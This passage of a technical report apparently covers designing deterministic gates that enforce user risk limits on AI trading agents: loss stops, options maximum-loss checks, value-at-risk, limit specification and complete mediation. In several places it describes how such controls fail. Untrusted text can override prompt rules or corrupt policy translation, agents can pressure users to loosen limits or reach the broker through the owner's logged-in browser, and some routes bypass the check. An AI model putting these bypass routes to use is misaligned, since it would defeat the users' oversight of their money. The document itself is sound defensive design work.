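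Ligatti and colleagues judge monitors by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent if it doesn't change the meaning of behaviour that already obeyed the policy. A gate that rejects every trade is sound but useless, and each rejection of a trade within the user's limits is a failure of transparency.

A gate that can add actions can't guarantee a loss limit by selling before the loss gets too large, because there may be no buyer at the price needed to stay within the limit. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) point out in *More Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can't always produce the action it needs. For example, if two parties have agreed to exchange signed documents and only one has signed, the monitor can't forge the other's signature.

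Monitors that add actions are also harder to combine than monitors that only block them. Two blocking monitors can be combined by requiring each action to satisfy both, but an action added by one monitor may break the other's rule. For example, if a loss stop sells 100 shares just as the agent's own sale of the same shares fills, the account ends up short 100 shares, even if the user has banned short sales. The loss stop's orders should therefore go through the same gate as the agent's.

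### Passive breaches

Suppose a user caps a holding at $10,000, and the account holds 99 shares at $100 each, worth $9,900. If the price rises 5%, the holding is worth $10,395. The account has then exceeded its limit without a trade, which is called a passive breach, even though the gate's approval of the purchase was correct.

The mildest response is to block further purchases and tell the user. The gate could also sell four shares to bring the holding down to $9,975. But the user would pay trading costs and perhaps tax on the gain, and the gate would have to sell again if the price kept rising. Some users would rather keep a holding that is doing well.

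Alternatively, the gate can stop purchases below the cap to leave room for price rises. To allow for a 5% rise under a $10,000 cap, it would stop purchases at $10,000 divided by 1.05, or about $9,520. At $100 a share, that means 95 shares, which would be worth $9,975 after the rise. The user can buy $400 less of the stock, and a 6% rise would still break the cap.

A breach in a short position is more urgent. The investor with 99 shares has gained $495, while someone who had shorted 99 shares would have the same $10,395 exposure but a $495 loss, and both would grow if the price kept rising.

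A stock can exceed its percentage limit even if its price doesn't change. Suppose a user caps a carmaker's stock at half of their account, which holds $4,800 of that stock and $5,200 of other shares. If the other shares fall 10%, the account is worth $9,480, and the carmaker makes up 50.6% of it.

### Price gaps and loss stops

A loss stop is supposed to sell when losses reach a set level, but prices can jump past that level. Suppose a $50,000 account is fully invested in shares, and the user wants to sell everything if it loses 5%, or $2,500. Bad news comes out overnight, and the shares open 12% lower. The account has lost $6,000 before the stop can act. A faster gate wouldn't have helped, because there was no chance to sell at a 5% loss.

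After the gap, the gate can require a sale or a minimum price, but not both. A market order will probably sell at around 12% below the previous close. A limit order at 5% below won't fill unless the price recovers, and losses may grow in the meantime. Borrowing increases the loss. If the user had borrowed another $50,000 to buy shares, the same opening would have cost them $12,000.

A useful loss limit has to include positions the account still holds. If the limit counted only realised losses, which are losses that a sale has made final, a gate could enforce it exactly by refusing every sale at a loss. But the account would then have to keep its losing shares however far they fell.

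The only way to guarantee a maximum loss on ordinary shares is to limit how much money is invested. An account with $2,500 invested in shares and no borrowing can't lose more than that, provided no more is invested after a loss. In the example, however, this would leave 95% of the account in cash.

Most users will accept a weaker guarantee. If they assume that prices never gap down by more than 12%, they can hold $2,500 divided by 0.12, or about $20,800, in shares. If they want to allow for a 20% gap, the cap falls to $12,500. The gate can enforce either cap exactly, but the loss limit holds only if prices don't gap down further than the user assumed.

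### The maximum loss of an options order

Options can put a firm limit on losses, because the seller of an option has to pay out however far the price moves. They can also lead to losses much larger than a user would expect from the size of an order.

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell 100 shares at a fixed price, the strike, until an expiry date. The seller receives a payment, the premium, and must buy the shares at the strike if the buyer exercises the option. Suppose an agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys one with a $95 strike on the same stock, with the same expiry date. It receives $1 a share more than it pays, or $100 in total.

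If the share price ends above $100, both options expire worthless and the account keeps the $100. If the price ends at $95 or below, the account loses $5 a share on the difference between the strikes but keeps the $1.00 a share, so it can lose at most $400.

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* uses this example to show what happens if the agent leaves out the bought put. The account might then have to pay $100 a share for worthless stock and lose $9,900, about 25 times as much as with the put. This calculation keeps the premium at $1.00 for comparison. The actual maximum loss would be slightly smaller because the agent wouldn't have paid for the protective put.

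Selling a call is even more dangerous if the account doesn't hold the shares. The seller of this uncovered call must deliver shares at the strike price, however much they cost by then. The table shows each position's result at expiry, assuming the account receives $1.00 a share in every case.

| Share price at expiry | Sell $100 put, buy $95 put | Sell $100 put only | Sell $100 call only |
|---|---|---|---|
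| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 | +$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 | +$100 |
| $100 | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $200 | +$100 | +$100 | −$9,900 |
| $300 | +$100 | +$100 | −$19,900 |

A gate can calculate the maximum loss without forecasting anything. If all the options are on one stock and expire together, a graph of the profit or loss at expiry against the share price consists of straight lines that bend only at the strikes. The gate therefore needs to calculate the result only at a price of zero and at each strike, take the worst, and then check whether losses keep growing as the price rises. If the account has sold more calls than it has bought, and doesn't hold 100 shares for each extra one, the loss is unlimited and the gate should reject the order.

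A cap on order size can't replace this calculation. Without the protective put, the order contains one contract instead of two, so it looks smaller. It also brings in cash, so it passes a cap on spending. In the study, 13 of the 26 systems could reach an unbounded loss, and four of those 13 enforced a size cap. A person asked to approve the order may also miss the problem, because the order looks like a routine trade that collects a premium. The approval request should show the maximum loss.

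Human traders have made the same mistake. The study describes a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. In 2018, after the price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might also owe their broker money.

The gate also has to test each leg, meaning each option in a combined order, on its own. If the two puts are sent as separate orders, the sold one may fill and the bought one may not. The agent might also sell the protective put later and keep the sold put open. A gate that tests only the complete spread would miss both cases.

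The safest approach is to send both legs as a single order, so that neither fills without the other. Alpaca-options-agent, a hackathon project in the study, does this. In a similar example from Bauer and colleagues' paper, a monitor holds back a customer's apples until payment arrives, then releases both actions together. If a broker handles the legs separately, the gate can require the agent to buy the protective put before selling the other put, and to close them in the reverse order.

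Even a complete spread limits the loss only until it expires. Suppose the share price is $97 when both puts expire on a Friday. The account has to buy 100 shares for $10,000, while the $95 put expires worthless. If the shares open at $85 on Monday, the account has lost $1,400 after counting the premium. It could avoid this loss by closing the spread before expiry, if it could find someone to trade with. None of the 26 systems had documented firm rules outside the model for such cases.

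### Value-at-risk limits

The maximum loss on a portfolio of ordinary shares is usually the whole investment, which is too pessimistic for everyday decisions. Many risk managers instead use value-at-risk, the loss an account should exceed on only a small share of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those days.

To calculate value-at-risk and expected shortfall, a gate could work out how much the proposed portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the past 100 trading days. Suppose the five worst losses are $6,000, $2,300, $1,500, $1,200 and $1,000, and the sixth is $900. The one-day value-at-risk at the 95% level is $900, because the portfolio would have lost more than that on only five of the 100 days. The expected shortfall is the average of the five worst losses, $2,400. If the worst loss were $20,000 instead of $6,000, value-at-risk would still be $900, but expected shortfall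 would rise to $5,200.

The gate can reject any proposal that would take one of these figures above a limit. The comparison is exact, but the figure is an estimate. If the 100 days don't include a 12% overnight fall, neither measure allows for one. A longer history may include such a fall, but older data can be a poor guide to today's market. The figure can also rise above the limit without a trade, as turbulent days replace calm ones in the 100-day window.

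An agent can also stay within a value-at-risk limit while taking a large risk. Suppose it sells only the $100 put when the shares cost $120. In 97 of 100 scenarios, the price stays above $100 and the account gains $100. In the other three, the price falls to $80 and the account loses $1,900. The 95% value-at-risk shows no loss, because losses occur in only 3% of scenarios. Expected shortfall is $1,100, and the account could lose up to $9,900. An agent that looks for the most profitable trades the limit allows will tend to find ones like this, even if it isn't trying to evade the limit.

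Options are also hard to model because their prices depend on implied volatility, which is how much traders expect the share price to move. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* gives the example of a 30-day call bought before a scheduled event, when implied volatility is 80%. By the paper's calculation, if implied volatility falls to 25% after the event, the buyer loses money unless the shares rise by more than 8.7%. A model that varies only share prices would miss this loss.

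A gate should calculate figures such as value-at-risk from its own data, because a limit based on the agent's volatility estimate relies on the agent it is meant to check. Even then, value-at-risk works better as a soft limit that prompts the user than as the only protection. Hard limits on exposure and on the maximum loss of options can catch trades whose risk the model misjudges.

### Letting risk-reducing trades through

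After a passive breach, the gate should still allow sales of part of the holding, so it needs an exemption for trades that reduce risk. For a single stock, the worst-case test already provides this exemption, because it rejects a sale only if the sale could leave the account too short.

The exemption should cover limits on exposure but not checks on price. A sale can reduce exposure and still be a terrible trade, especially if there are few buyers, as there probably were for Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

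US margin rules have a similar way of identifying trades that add risk. Under FINRA standards that replaced the old day-trading rules in 2026, brokers must check whether a customer's account falls short of its required margin during the day. This check is required only for days with a transaction that reduces the account's "intraday margin level". ACA Group's *FINRA Ends the Pattern Day Trader Rule* explains that such a transaction reduces how much the customer could withdraw while still meeting the margin requirement. Its examples are short sales and purchases that don't close a short position. Brokers can either block trades that would create a shortfall or calculate the shortfall, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Replacing Day Trading Margin with Intraday Standards*.

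This test depends on margin, so a short sale counts as adding risk if it ties up more of the customer's money, even if the customer made it to protect other holdings.

Hedges make the exemption hard to define. Suppose an account holds $9,000 of technology shares, and the agent proposes shorting $6,000 of a fund that tracks the technology sector. Net exposure, which subtracts short positions from holdings, would fall from $9,000 to $3,000. Gross exposure, which adds them together, would rise from $9,000 to $15,000.

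If the shares and the fund both fall 10%, the account loses $300 instead of $900. But if the shares fall 10% while the fund rises 10%, the account loses $1,500. Whether the trade reduces risk depends on how closely the two prices move together, so the gate would need a model of that relationship to check it.

Exempting every trade that lowers net exposure would be too lenient. An account with $90,000 of shares and $87,000 of short positions also has a net exposure of $3,000, but it could lose far more than that if the shares fell while the shorted assets rose. Exempting every trade that closes a position would be no safer, because the position may be protecting another one, as the $95 put does.

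A more cautious rule is to exempt a proposal only if it doesn't worsen any measure the user has limited. Selling part of an oversized holding would usually qualify. The technology hedge wouldn't qualify because it raises gross exposure, but the gate could still accept it under the ordinary limits. To allow this hedge, the user would need to set the cap on gross exposure to at least $15,000 in advance.

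## How do a user's wishes become rules the gate can check?

The gate can check a proposed trade against a $15,000 cap on gross exposure, but users often start with something vaguer. Someone who tells an agent "don't lose more than 5%" may know exactly what they mean, but the gate can't apply the instruction until the user specifies the starting value, which losses count, and what should happen at 5%.

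### What "don't lose more than 5%" can mean

Suppose a user deposits $10,000 on 1 June. The account grows to a peak of $12,000 in August, closes at $11,500 one day in September, and is worth $11,300 the next morning. Of the $700 fall since the peak, $250 was lost on shares the agent has since sold, and $450 is on shares the account still holds.

| Reading of the limit | Loss so far | Past 5%? |
|---|---|---|
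| From the deposit, at market prices | None: the account is up 13% | No |
| From the peak, at market prices | $700, or 5.8% | Yes |
| From the previous day's close, at market prices | $200, or 1.7% | No |
| From the peak, counting only completed sales | $250, or 2.1% | No |

Only the second reading stops the agent, and the others can allow much larger losses than the user had in mind. If the limit counts from the deposit, the account can fall from $12,000 to $9,500, or 21%, before the gate acts. A daily limit misses slow declines. An account that loses 2% a day for ten days ends up 18% down without ever reaching a 5% daily limit.

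A user can combine a daily loss limit with a limit on losses from the peak, but the daily limit has to be tighter to make any difference. The peak is never below the previous close, so a 5% daily loss means a loss of at least 5% from the peak. A pair such as 2% a day and 10% from the peak would catch both a sudden malfunction and a slow decline.

Deposits and withdrawals complicate the calculation. If the user withdraws $1,000 from the $11,300 account, its value falls by almost 9% without any trading loss. If they deposit $1,000 instead, the account rises to $12,300, above its old peak, and the earlier loss no longer shows. The gate can correct for this by scaling the peak by the same percentage as the deposit or withdrawal changes the account. After the withdrawal, the peak becomes $12,000 × 10,300 / 11,300, or about $10,938, and the account is still 5.8% below it.

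The response to a breach matters as much as the measurement. If the gate only blocks new purchases and the $11,300 is all in shares, another 10% fall would leave the account at $10,170, about 15% below its peak. Selling everything at the breach would keep the loss near 5.8%, unless prices dropped sharply before the sale. But the user would miss any recovery and might owe tax on earlier gains.

Trading also has to restart at some point. If the user switches it back on at $11,300 and the gate still measures losses from $12,000, the gate will immediately block purchases again. If it measures from $11,300 instead, the agent can lose another 5%. Five such losses in a row would total about 23%.

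A complete version of the rule might be: "When the account's market value, adjusted for deposits and withdrawals, is more than 5% below its highest daily close, reject every proposal that adds risk until the user restarts trading." Few people would write that unprompted. They can more easily check a message with a dollar figure, such as "Purchases will stop below $11,400."

### Fixed fields in an app

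Coinbase gives users a form to fill in. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported on 11 November that the company's Agent Controls let users set a maximum size for each trade, a maximum volume per 24 hours, and an "auto-stop" at a percentage loss they choose. A fourth control will let users choose which categories of product an agent can trade, but it had not launched when The Paypers described the release.

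Each number in a form has one meaning as long as the company defines the field. Coinbase's documentation defines its two limits in dollars well. The volume limit covers a rolling 24 hours, so an agent can't use up one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. The limits apply to both new and edited orders. Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it, without fees, so a market order can fill for more than the estimate. Coinbase refuses an order it can't value if a limit applies.

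Auto-stop is less clear. In The Paypers' example, trading halts once the portfolio is down by more than 5%, but the article doesn't say what starting value the loss is measured from. A customer with the account in the table couldn't tell whether the agent would stop. Once auto-stop triggers, the agent places no more trades until the user turns trading back on in the app. Coinbase's documentation of its safety limits doesn't mention auto-stop.

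Users can't express a wish if the form has no field for it. For example, none of the Agent Controls caps how much of the account can be in one coin. With a daily volume limit of $500, an agent could put an entire $10,000 account into a single coin in 20 days. The planned product permissions wouldn't prevent this, since they work by category.

The two dollar limits also don't apply to closing a position. This lets the agent reduce risk after it has used up its allowance, but the agent could also close a futures position the user holds as a hedge. Coinbase advises users to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with what they're willing to risk. That is a good safeguard for spot crypto (coins the user buys outright), but these isolated portfolios don't support futures.

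### Plain language translated by a model

A gate's developer could let users describe their limits in their own words, rather than offering more fields, and have a language model turn the description into rules. Xia and colleagues describe prototypes that translate policies this way, but warn that the translation adds non-determinism to a layer that should be deterministic. The same sentence might produce a limit measured from the peak on one attempt and from the deposit on the next.

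When Coinbase tested how models turn instructions into orders, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT created the order in one turn. Weaker models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as ether priced in dollars instead of ether priced in USDC, a token that tracks the dollar. Coinbase tested orders, not limits, but a mistake in a limit could be worse because it would affect every later proposal.

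If the model reinterprets the user's sentence for every proposal, identical proposals can get different answers, and the gate loses its main advantage over an in-model check. The model can instead translate the sentence into a rule once and have the user approve it. The gate can then apply that rule as predictably as a number from a form, although the user may still approve a wrong translation.

Xia and colleagues recommend validating translations against deterministic test sets instead of trusting the model's raw answers. For the loss limit, one test might check that a purchase passes when the account is worth $11,401 and fails at $11,399. But writing such tests requires knowing the right answers, and only the user knows them for a personal limit.

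Software can help by finding a case where two plausible translations of the user's wishes disagree, then showing the user a question such as "Your account is up 13% since June but 5.8% below its August peak. Should the agent still be able to buy?" Either answer rules out one translation, and the user doesn't have to read any code.

Some wishes are too vague to become rules without more detail. "Avoid risky companies" needs a list of companies or a measure of risk. A value-at-risk limit needs a confidence level, a holding period and a stretch of past data, all of which Xia and colleagues ask researchers to report. The translation software should ask the user for missing settings instead of choosing them silently.

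An instruction given only in conversation with the agent is still an in-model check. For example, Coinbase lets agents spend up to 5 USDC per payment on market data and suggests that users give the agent a total research budget, but it warns that its servers do not enforce that budget over a session. An agent told to spend no more than $1 could therefore spend $5 on its first purchase.

### Policies as statements to prove

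A more ambitious approach is to write the limits in formal logic. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes the Lean-Agent Protocol, which uses Lean 4, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks whether each proof follows from its starting assumptions.

In the protocol's first step, a compliance officer writes a rule in English. Rashie's example is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system for mathematical proofs, then translates the rule into Lean. If the translation compiles, the protocol stores it for later use.

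When an agent proposes a trade, other software intercepts the request, extracts its details and the current state of the account, and turns them into a statement for the kernel to check. Suppose the account has $10,000 of capital and the limit for a trade is $1,000. For a $900 trade, the kernel checks that 900 is at most 1,000. It can verify this, so the trade goes ahead. A $1,200 trade would need a proof that 1,200 is at most 1,000, which doesn't exist, so the protocol blocks the trade.

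For a simple cap, this gives the same answer as one line of ordinary code. Formal logic is more useful for proving something about a whole set of rules. Rashie points to Cedar, Amazon's language for rules about who can access what. Amazon used Lean to prove that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, in whatever order the software evaluates them. A similar proof for a trading gate might show that no sequence of accepted orders can exceed a cap at given prices. The gate's developer would need to prove this only once, and every user would benefit.

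Rashie reports no experiment on translating policies or checking trades, but claims that the protocol offers "cryptographic-level compliance certainty". The paper's figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar. Rashie defers testing the translation's accuracy to the first phase of a planned rollout, in which the system would check trades without blocking them and staff would compare its results with their own.

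The 10% rule has at least three readings. Each would compile, and the kernel would enforce any of them perfectly, so it is crucial to choose the one the user meant. Suppose the firm has $10,000 in the morning and an agent wants to make several $1,000 trades. If the rule caps each trade at 10% of the morning's capital, ten trades can use up all the money. If it caps the day's total, the first trade reaches the limit and the second fails. If "available" means what is left, the first trade leaves $9,000 and the limit for the second is $900.

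Rashie argues that Lean's compiler catches Aristotle's errors and that Aristotle then repairs them. For example, Aristotle sometimes confuses sequences that always decrease with ones that may also stay level. In a mathematics competition, Lean can expose such an error because the organizers have fixed the statement to be proved. But a user's policy has no formal version until Aristotle writes one. If Aristotle writes "below 10%" where the user meant "at most 10%", the compiler has no correct version to check it against. As Rashie acknowledges, the output is correct only relative to the formalized statement.

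The paper also describes how an attacker could exploit the translation. If malicious text leads Aristotle to translate a restricted action as a permitted one, the kernel will approve the violation. Rashie suggests a fixed table that links each financial term to one Lean symbol. This would make translations more consistent, but someone would still have to check the table and the resulting rule against what the user wanted.

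For an ordinary investor, a form with well-defined fields is probably the best basis for an envelope. A language model can help fill it in, and the user then approves the final values.

### Who can change the limits

Coinbase keeps the agent from changing a user's limits by having the user change them through a logged-in account protected by a password and two-factor authentication, according to The Paypers. The agent can still read the limits, so if $300 remains, it can propose a trade that fits.

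This separation fails if the agent controls a browser where the user is already logged in, or can read the messages containing the security codes. A safer gate would require confirmation on a separate device, such as a phone that no agent can access.

Cobo's *spend limits* describes a stricter design for a crypto wallet that agents can use. The limits are part of an agreement, or "pact", and stay fixed once it is active, so nobody can loosen them during a task, but the user can't tighten them either.

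An agent that can't change the settings can still ask the user to change them. After a rejection, it might tell the user that the cap is out of date and that a good opportunity is about to disappear. The user may also want to raise a loss limit to win back losses. A gate should therefore apply tighter limits immediately but delay looser ones, perhaps until the next day, and then ask the user to confirm them. Xia and colleagues similarly say that a manual review when restarting after a halt helps prevent decisions made under stress.

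Delaying an increase in a limit can also do harm. A user who needs a higher cap on gross exposure to hedge their technology shares may not want to wait overnight while the shares fall. The gate could let the user approve that single order on their phone and leave the cap unchanged. This makes the cap a soft limit for that order, so users should decide beforehand which limits allow such exceptions.

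The gate has to distinguish tightening from loosening because it applies different rules to each. A change is a tightening if the new envelope accepts nothing that the old one would have rejected. For a single cap, the gate only has to compare two numbers, but other changes are harder to classify. Moving the starting point of the 5% limit from the peak to the deposit doesn't change the number, but in the example it would let the agent buy again, so it counts as a loosening. If a change tightens one limit and loosens another, the gate should delay the looser part.

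Tightening a limit that triggers sales can cause immediate selling. Suppose a user's stop sells everything when the account falls 10% below its peak, and the account is now 7% below. If the user tightens the stop to 5%, the gate would start selling at once. It should warn the user of this before accepting the change.

The gate should number every version of the envelope and record who changed it, when, and through which channel. Each entry in the decision log should include the number of the version that applied. Otherwise, someone who replays a June decision with September's limits may get a different answer and wrongly conclude that the gate failed.

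### Limits that are too loose or too tight

A $50,000 cap on each order does nothing in a $10,000 account that can't borrow. Users may set such a cap to avoid interruptions, or set a reasonable one and forget to lower it after withdrawing most of their money. The gate can flag any cap that an order couldn't reach even if it used all the money in the account.

Tight limits cause false rejections, where the gate blocks a trade the user wants. Suppose a user moves $3,000 between funds every month but has capped each order at $2,500. The gate will reject the transfer every month until the user splits it, raises the cap or turns the gate off. Turning the gate off is the worst outcome, because it also removes the user's other limits.

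Before a new limit takes effect, the gate can replay the account's past orders and show which ones the limit would have blocked. A limit that would have blocked every monthly transaction is too tight. One that would have blocked nothing in a year may be too loose, though a limit against rare accidents should seldom block anything. A replay can't show how a new agent will behave, so the user should look at the results again after the agent's first few weeks.

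Early warnings like CME's can also make tight limits more bearable. Coinbase's *SpendControls*, software settings for agents' payments, lets developers choose the thresholds.

### Limits that conflict

Simple caps can't contradict one another, because the gate can satisfy all of them by rejecting every proposal. Conflicts can arise when the user also requires a minimum or an action. Suppose a user caps trading at $4,000 a day and wants the gate to sell everything after a 5% loss. If the account holds $9,000 of shares, selling them within the daily cap would take three days.

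*LiveMACE* (2026), a test of how language-model agents trade in changing markets, gives its agents a ranked set of rules that can similarly conflict. An agent should keep 5% to 15% of its portfolio in cash and spread any position change larger than 10% of the portfolio over several intervals. If a deposit leaves the portfolio 40% in cash and the agent is buying a single asset, it has to move at least 25% of the portfolio to get back within the cash range. Spreading that purchase over several intervals follows the second rule but breaks the first until cash falls to 15%.

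Ranking the rules in advance settles such cases. In the loss-stop example, the user would probably want the sale to override the daily cap, as long as it only closes existing holdings. The gate can find many conflicts during setup by testing each required action against every cap, then prompt the user to choose which rule takes priority. If it waits until the stop triggers, the user may have to decide while the market is falling.

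### Defaults for users who set nothing

Many users will never open the settings page, so the defaults may be their only limits. Coinbase says that an agent's orders have no cap if the user sets no limits, and that a limit of 0 pauses all of the agent's orders. A user who clears a field to stop the agent would therefore remove the cap instead.

A safer default is to block an agent from trading until the user approves an envelope, and to offer a cautious one they can accept with one click. For a $10,000 account, it might allow only listed shares, with no borrowing, short sales, options or transfers out. It could limit orders to $500 each and $2,000 in total over any 24 hours, and holdings in any one company to $2,000. The gate would block purchases once the account fell 10% below its peak, but it wouldn't sell anything automatically, because a forced sale is hard to undo and the user never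 asked for one.

These numbers are a matter of judgment, because we found no user study that tested whether people set the limits they intend or how often they switch them off. A survey that PYMNTS cites found that 63% of consumers would let an agent compare credit offers and 49% would let it complete and submit an application, but it didn't measure whether they could write limits for those tasks. A useful study would ask users to set a 5% loss limit, show them accounts like the one in the table, and count how often the gate's decision surprised them.

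## How can the gate cover every source of orders?

The gate can enforce limits only on orders that pass through it, so it can cover every source only if there is no other way to trade. Suppose the owner of the $10,000 account has capped orders at $2,500, and their agent sends every trade through the gate. Last year the owner also gave a spreadsheet script its own access to the account, and the broker's phone app still makes a purchase every Monday. The cap doesn't apply to the script's orders or the app's purchases because they reach the broker without going through the gate.

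### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) introduced the name "reference monitor" for this kind of check. The report advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Most machines of the time kept one user's program out of another's memory, but they suspended this protection for the operating system, which needed access to everything. An attacker could therefore bypass the protection by getting the operating system to fetch a secret file.

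Anderson proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use a program, file or device with what the user is allowed to do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every attempt goes through it, including attempts by the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test, so that they can be sure it is correct.

Operating systems already contained 100,000 instructions or more, which Anderson thought was too many to validate, so the plan put the security functions in a small core.

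Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object, even while the system is starting up, recovering from a failure, shutting down or under maintenance. Another, least privilege, means giving each program and user only the access their job requires.

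A rule in an agent's prompt can't meet Anderson's conditions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a security study of AI agents, points out that such a rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is meant to control, so the text can override it. The check must sit outside the model and cover every path an order can take. Using a second model as the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because it still reads text that the agent controls.

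Comparing an order with a cap is simple arithmetic, but the gate also needs a parser, a price feed, a record of open orders and a connection to the broker. An error in any of these can let a bad order through, so research and forecasting should stay outside the gate to keep it small. Saltzer and Schroeder add that someone has to look for errors that open an unwanted path, because people doing ordinary work don't try those paths and so don't notice the errors.

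### Who holds the credentials

A broker accepts orders from whoever has valid credentials, such as a password or an API key (a secret code that identifies a program). The gate should therefore hold the only credentials that can place orders. The agent gets a read-only key and a way to send proposals to the gate, so the broker refuses any order the agent tries to place directly. If the broker offers only keys that can both read and trade, the agent should get no key, and the gate has to fetch positions and prices for it.

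*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes the same arrangement for agents that manage cloud computing systems. The agents have no standing rights to change anything, and every interface that can make a change accepts only the gate's credentials. US market rules similarly require brokers to keep their risk checks under their direct and exclusive control.

Trading accounts tend to accumulate credentials. Connect Trade (2026), a company that connects financial apps to more than 20 brokers, advertises that customers can link an account with one click and no API keys. Every such link gives another company's software a way to trade in the account. When setting up a gate, the owner should check the broker's list of keys and connected apps and revoke any that can trade, except the gate's own.

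The owner's password is harder to deal with, because the owner still needs it. A gate on the user's side can't block a browser agent that logs in with that password. The broker can try to block such agents, as Cohen reports Schwab is doing. At other brokers, the owner has to keep the password, and the device that receives login codes, away from every agent.

### Counting the routes

Controlling the credentials works only if someone has found every way to place an order. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that mediation is complete only if the agent has no way to act except through the gate, so the agent has to be isolated from everything else.

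*Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of controls in software for building agents, compares several ways to keep calls from bypassing the gate. The weakest is to put the gate at the one point in the code where the agent calls its tools and rely on programmers never to write a call that bypasses it. A scanner can look for such calls, but it misses those in other companies' code and those the software builds while running. *Stop Means Stop* claims only that scanning makes accidental bypasses less likely.

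Network rules are stronger because they don't rely on programmers to route every order through the gate. They let the agent's tools connect only to the gate's computer, so a direct call to the broker that someone forgot to remove will fail. The agent also needs news and prices, which the gate's computer can fetch from an approved list of sites. Open web access would weaken the isolation because the agent might reach another service that can trade in the account.

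Counting the routes can reveal that some bypass the check. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an experimental operating system for agents, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". A rebuilt test that listed every path from an agent to the system found 59, of which only 43 went through a check. The paper now reports complete mediation for two parts of the system but not for a third.

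For a brokerage, the list should cover every account, instrument type and action, including amendments, transfers and option exercises. The owner or developer can then try each item while bypassing the gate, using a simulated account if the broker has one, and confirm that the broker refuses it.

The kinds of orders that agents can place also change. Robinhood's agents could trade only shares in May 2026, but by July they could also trade options. A gate written in May would have had no tests for options. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a system should allow only what someone has explicitly permitted. The gate should therefore reject every options order until its developer adds the right checks.

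An agent can also spend a user's money without placing a trade. Robinhood launched trading agents together with a virtual credit card for agents, which has its own spending limit and optional approval of each purchase, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. A gate that checks only trades wouldn't count those purchases. A user who wants to limit an agent to $1,000 in total would have to divide that amount between the two products or put both behind the same gate.

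### Sending exactly what the gate approved

If the gate approves an order but lets the agent send it, the agent can send a different one. A gate that holds the credentials and writes the order itself avoids this. The order sent can still differ from the one approved when one program checks orders and another sends them, or when the owner approves an order on a phone and the gate sends it a minute later.

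One solution is to attach the approval to a digest, a short code computed from every field of the order. If anything changes 20 shares to 200, the digest changes too. The program that sends the order recomputes the digest and sends the order only if the two match. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* recommends this for human confirmations, which should also go through a channel the agent doesn't control.

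Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise an agent could reuse the approval for a $2,000 purchase to buy another $2,000 of shares and exceed the user's risk limits.

A matching digest doesn't show that anyone independent approved the order. The token from tastytrade's simulated run, for example, ties the order to the simulation, but the agent can obtain and use it without anyone's approval. In *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a model can propose an action, but a different authority has to grant permission for that specific action. The paper assumes there is no other route to execution, which each installation has to ensure for itself.

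Complete mediation also applies when the gate recovers from a crash. If the gate crashes after sending an order but before the broker replies, it might send the order again after restarting and buy twice. *Vibe-Trading* (2026), a system for trading agents, treats such an order as unresolved and checks the broker's records before resubmitting it. On one of its connections to the broker Alpaca, it saves the order's identifying number before contacting the broker, so it can use the number after a crash to find out what happened to the order.

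The agent also has to know whether the gate refused its order. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a security monitor that can hold an agent's actions before releasing them, notes that the monitor must report a refusal so that the agent doesn't continue as if the action had taken place. An agent that wrongly believes its hedge went through might buy more of the shares it thinks it has hedged.

### Human and emergency orders

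Owners' own trades should go through the gate too, even though owners set the limits. Owners can make typing errors, and the gate can't check an agent's orders correctly without a record of the owner's. Suppose the account holds 70 shares. The gate approves an agent's order to sell 50, and at the same moment the owner sells 40 in the broker's app. If both orders fill, the account is short 20 shares.

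The gate can check the owner's own trades in advance if they place them through its app. If they use the broker's app, only a gate at the broker can do this. Any other gate can only import the trades afterwards and use the new holdings for its next decision. The gate also needs to import recurring purchases and old open orders on its first day, which is the start-up case in Saltzer and Schroeder's definition.

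Building an emergency mode into the gate is better than giving emergency software, such as a button that sells everything, its own connection to the broker. With a separate connection, the code that people test least often can place the largest orders with no checks. The emergency mode could ignore the daily volume cap and accept only sales of existing holdings, while still ensuring that the account doesn't end up short.

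The owner can contact the broker directly while the gate is down. This is a deliberate exception to complete mediation, so no agent should be able to use it.

### Identifying the source without trusting it

The gate does not consider who proposed a trade when it checks whether the trade fits the envelope. Saltzer and Schroeder say that complete mediation still requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The gate uses these identities to reject requests from unknown sources, accept limit changes only from the owner, and record who proposed each trade.

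Each agent, script and person should have a separate credential that works at the gate but not at the broker. If one of three agents starts sending dozens of oversized orders, the log shows which one, and the owner can cut it off without stopping the other two. If they shared a credential, the owner would have to stop all three to be safe.

An owner may want a tighter limit for a new agent, say $500 per order instead of $2,500. This is safe if the gate applies it in addition to the shared envelope. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (2026) describes a gate for crypto trading that also tightens limits when the information behind a proposal is less trustworthy. Tightening can only block more trades, but loosening limits for trusted sources would be dangerous because anyone who could forge the trust label could make larger trades.

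A good track record shouldn't loosen the limits either. In *Vibe-Trading*, the agent's authority comes only from an expiring mandate that the user grants for a particular broker connection. Research results and simulated trading profits never extend that authority, though a user persuaded by them can grant a new mandate.

### Where to put the gate

A gate can run on the user's machine, as a separate service, at the broker or at the exchange. Each location covers different orders.

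| Location | Orders it can cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User's machine | Those from programs on that machine | An agent that controls the machine may change the gate or copy its credentials |
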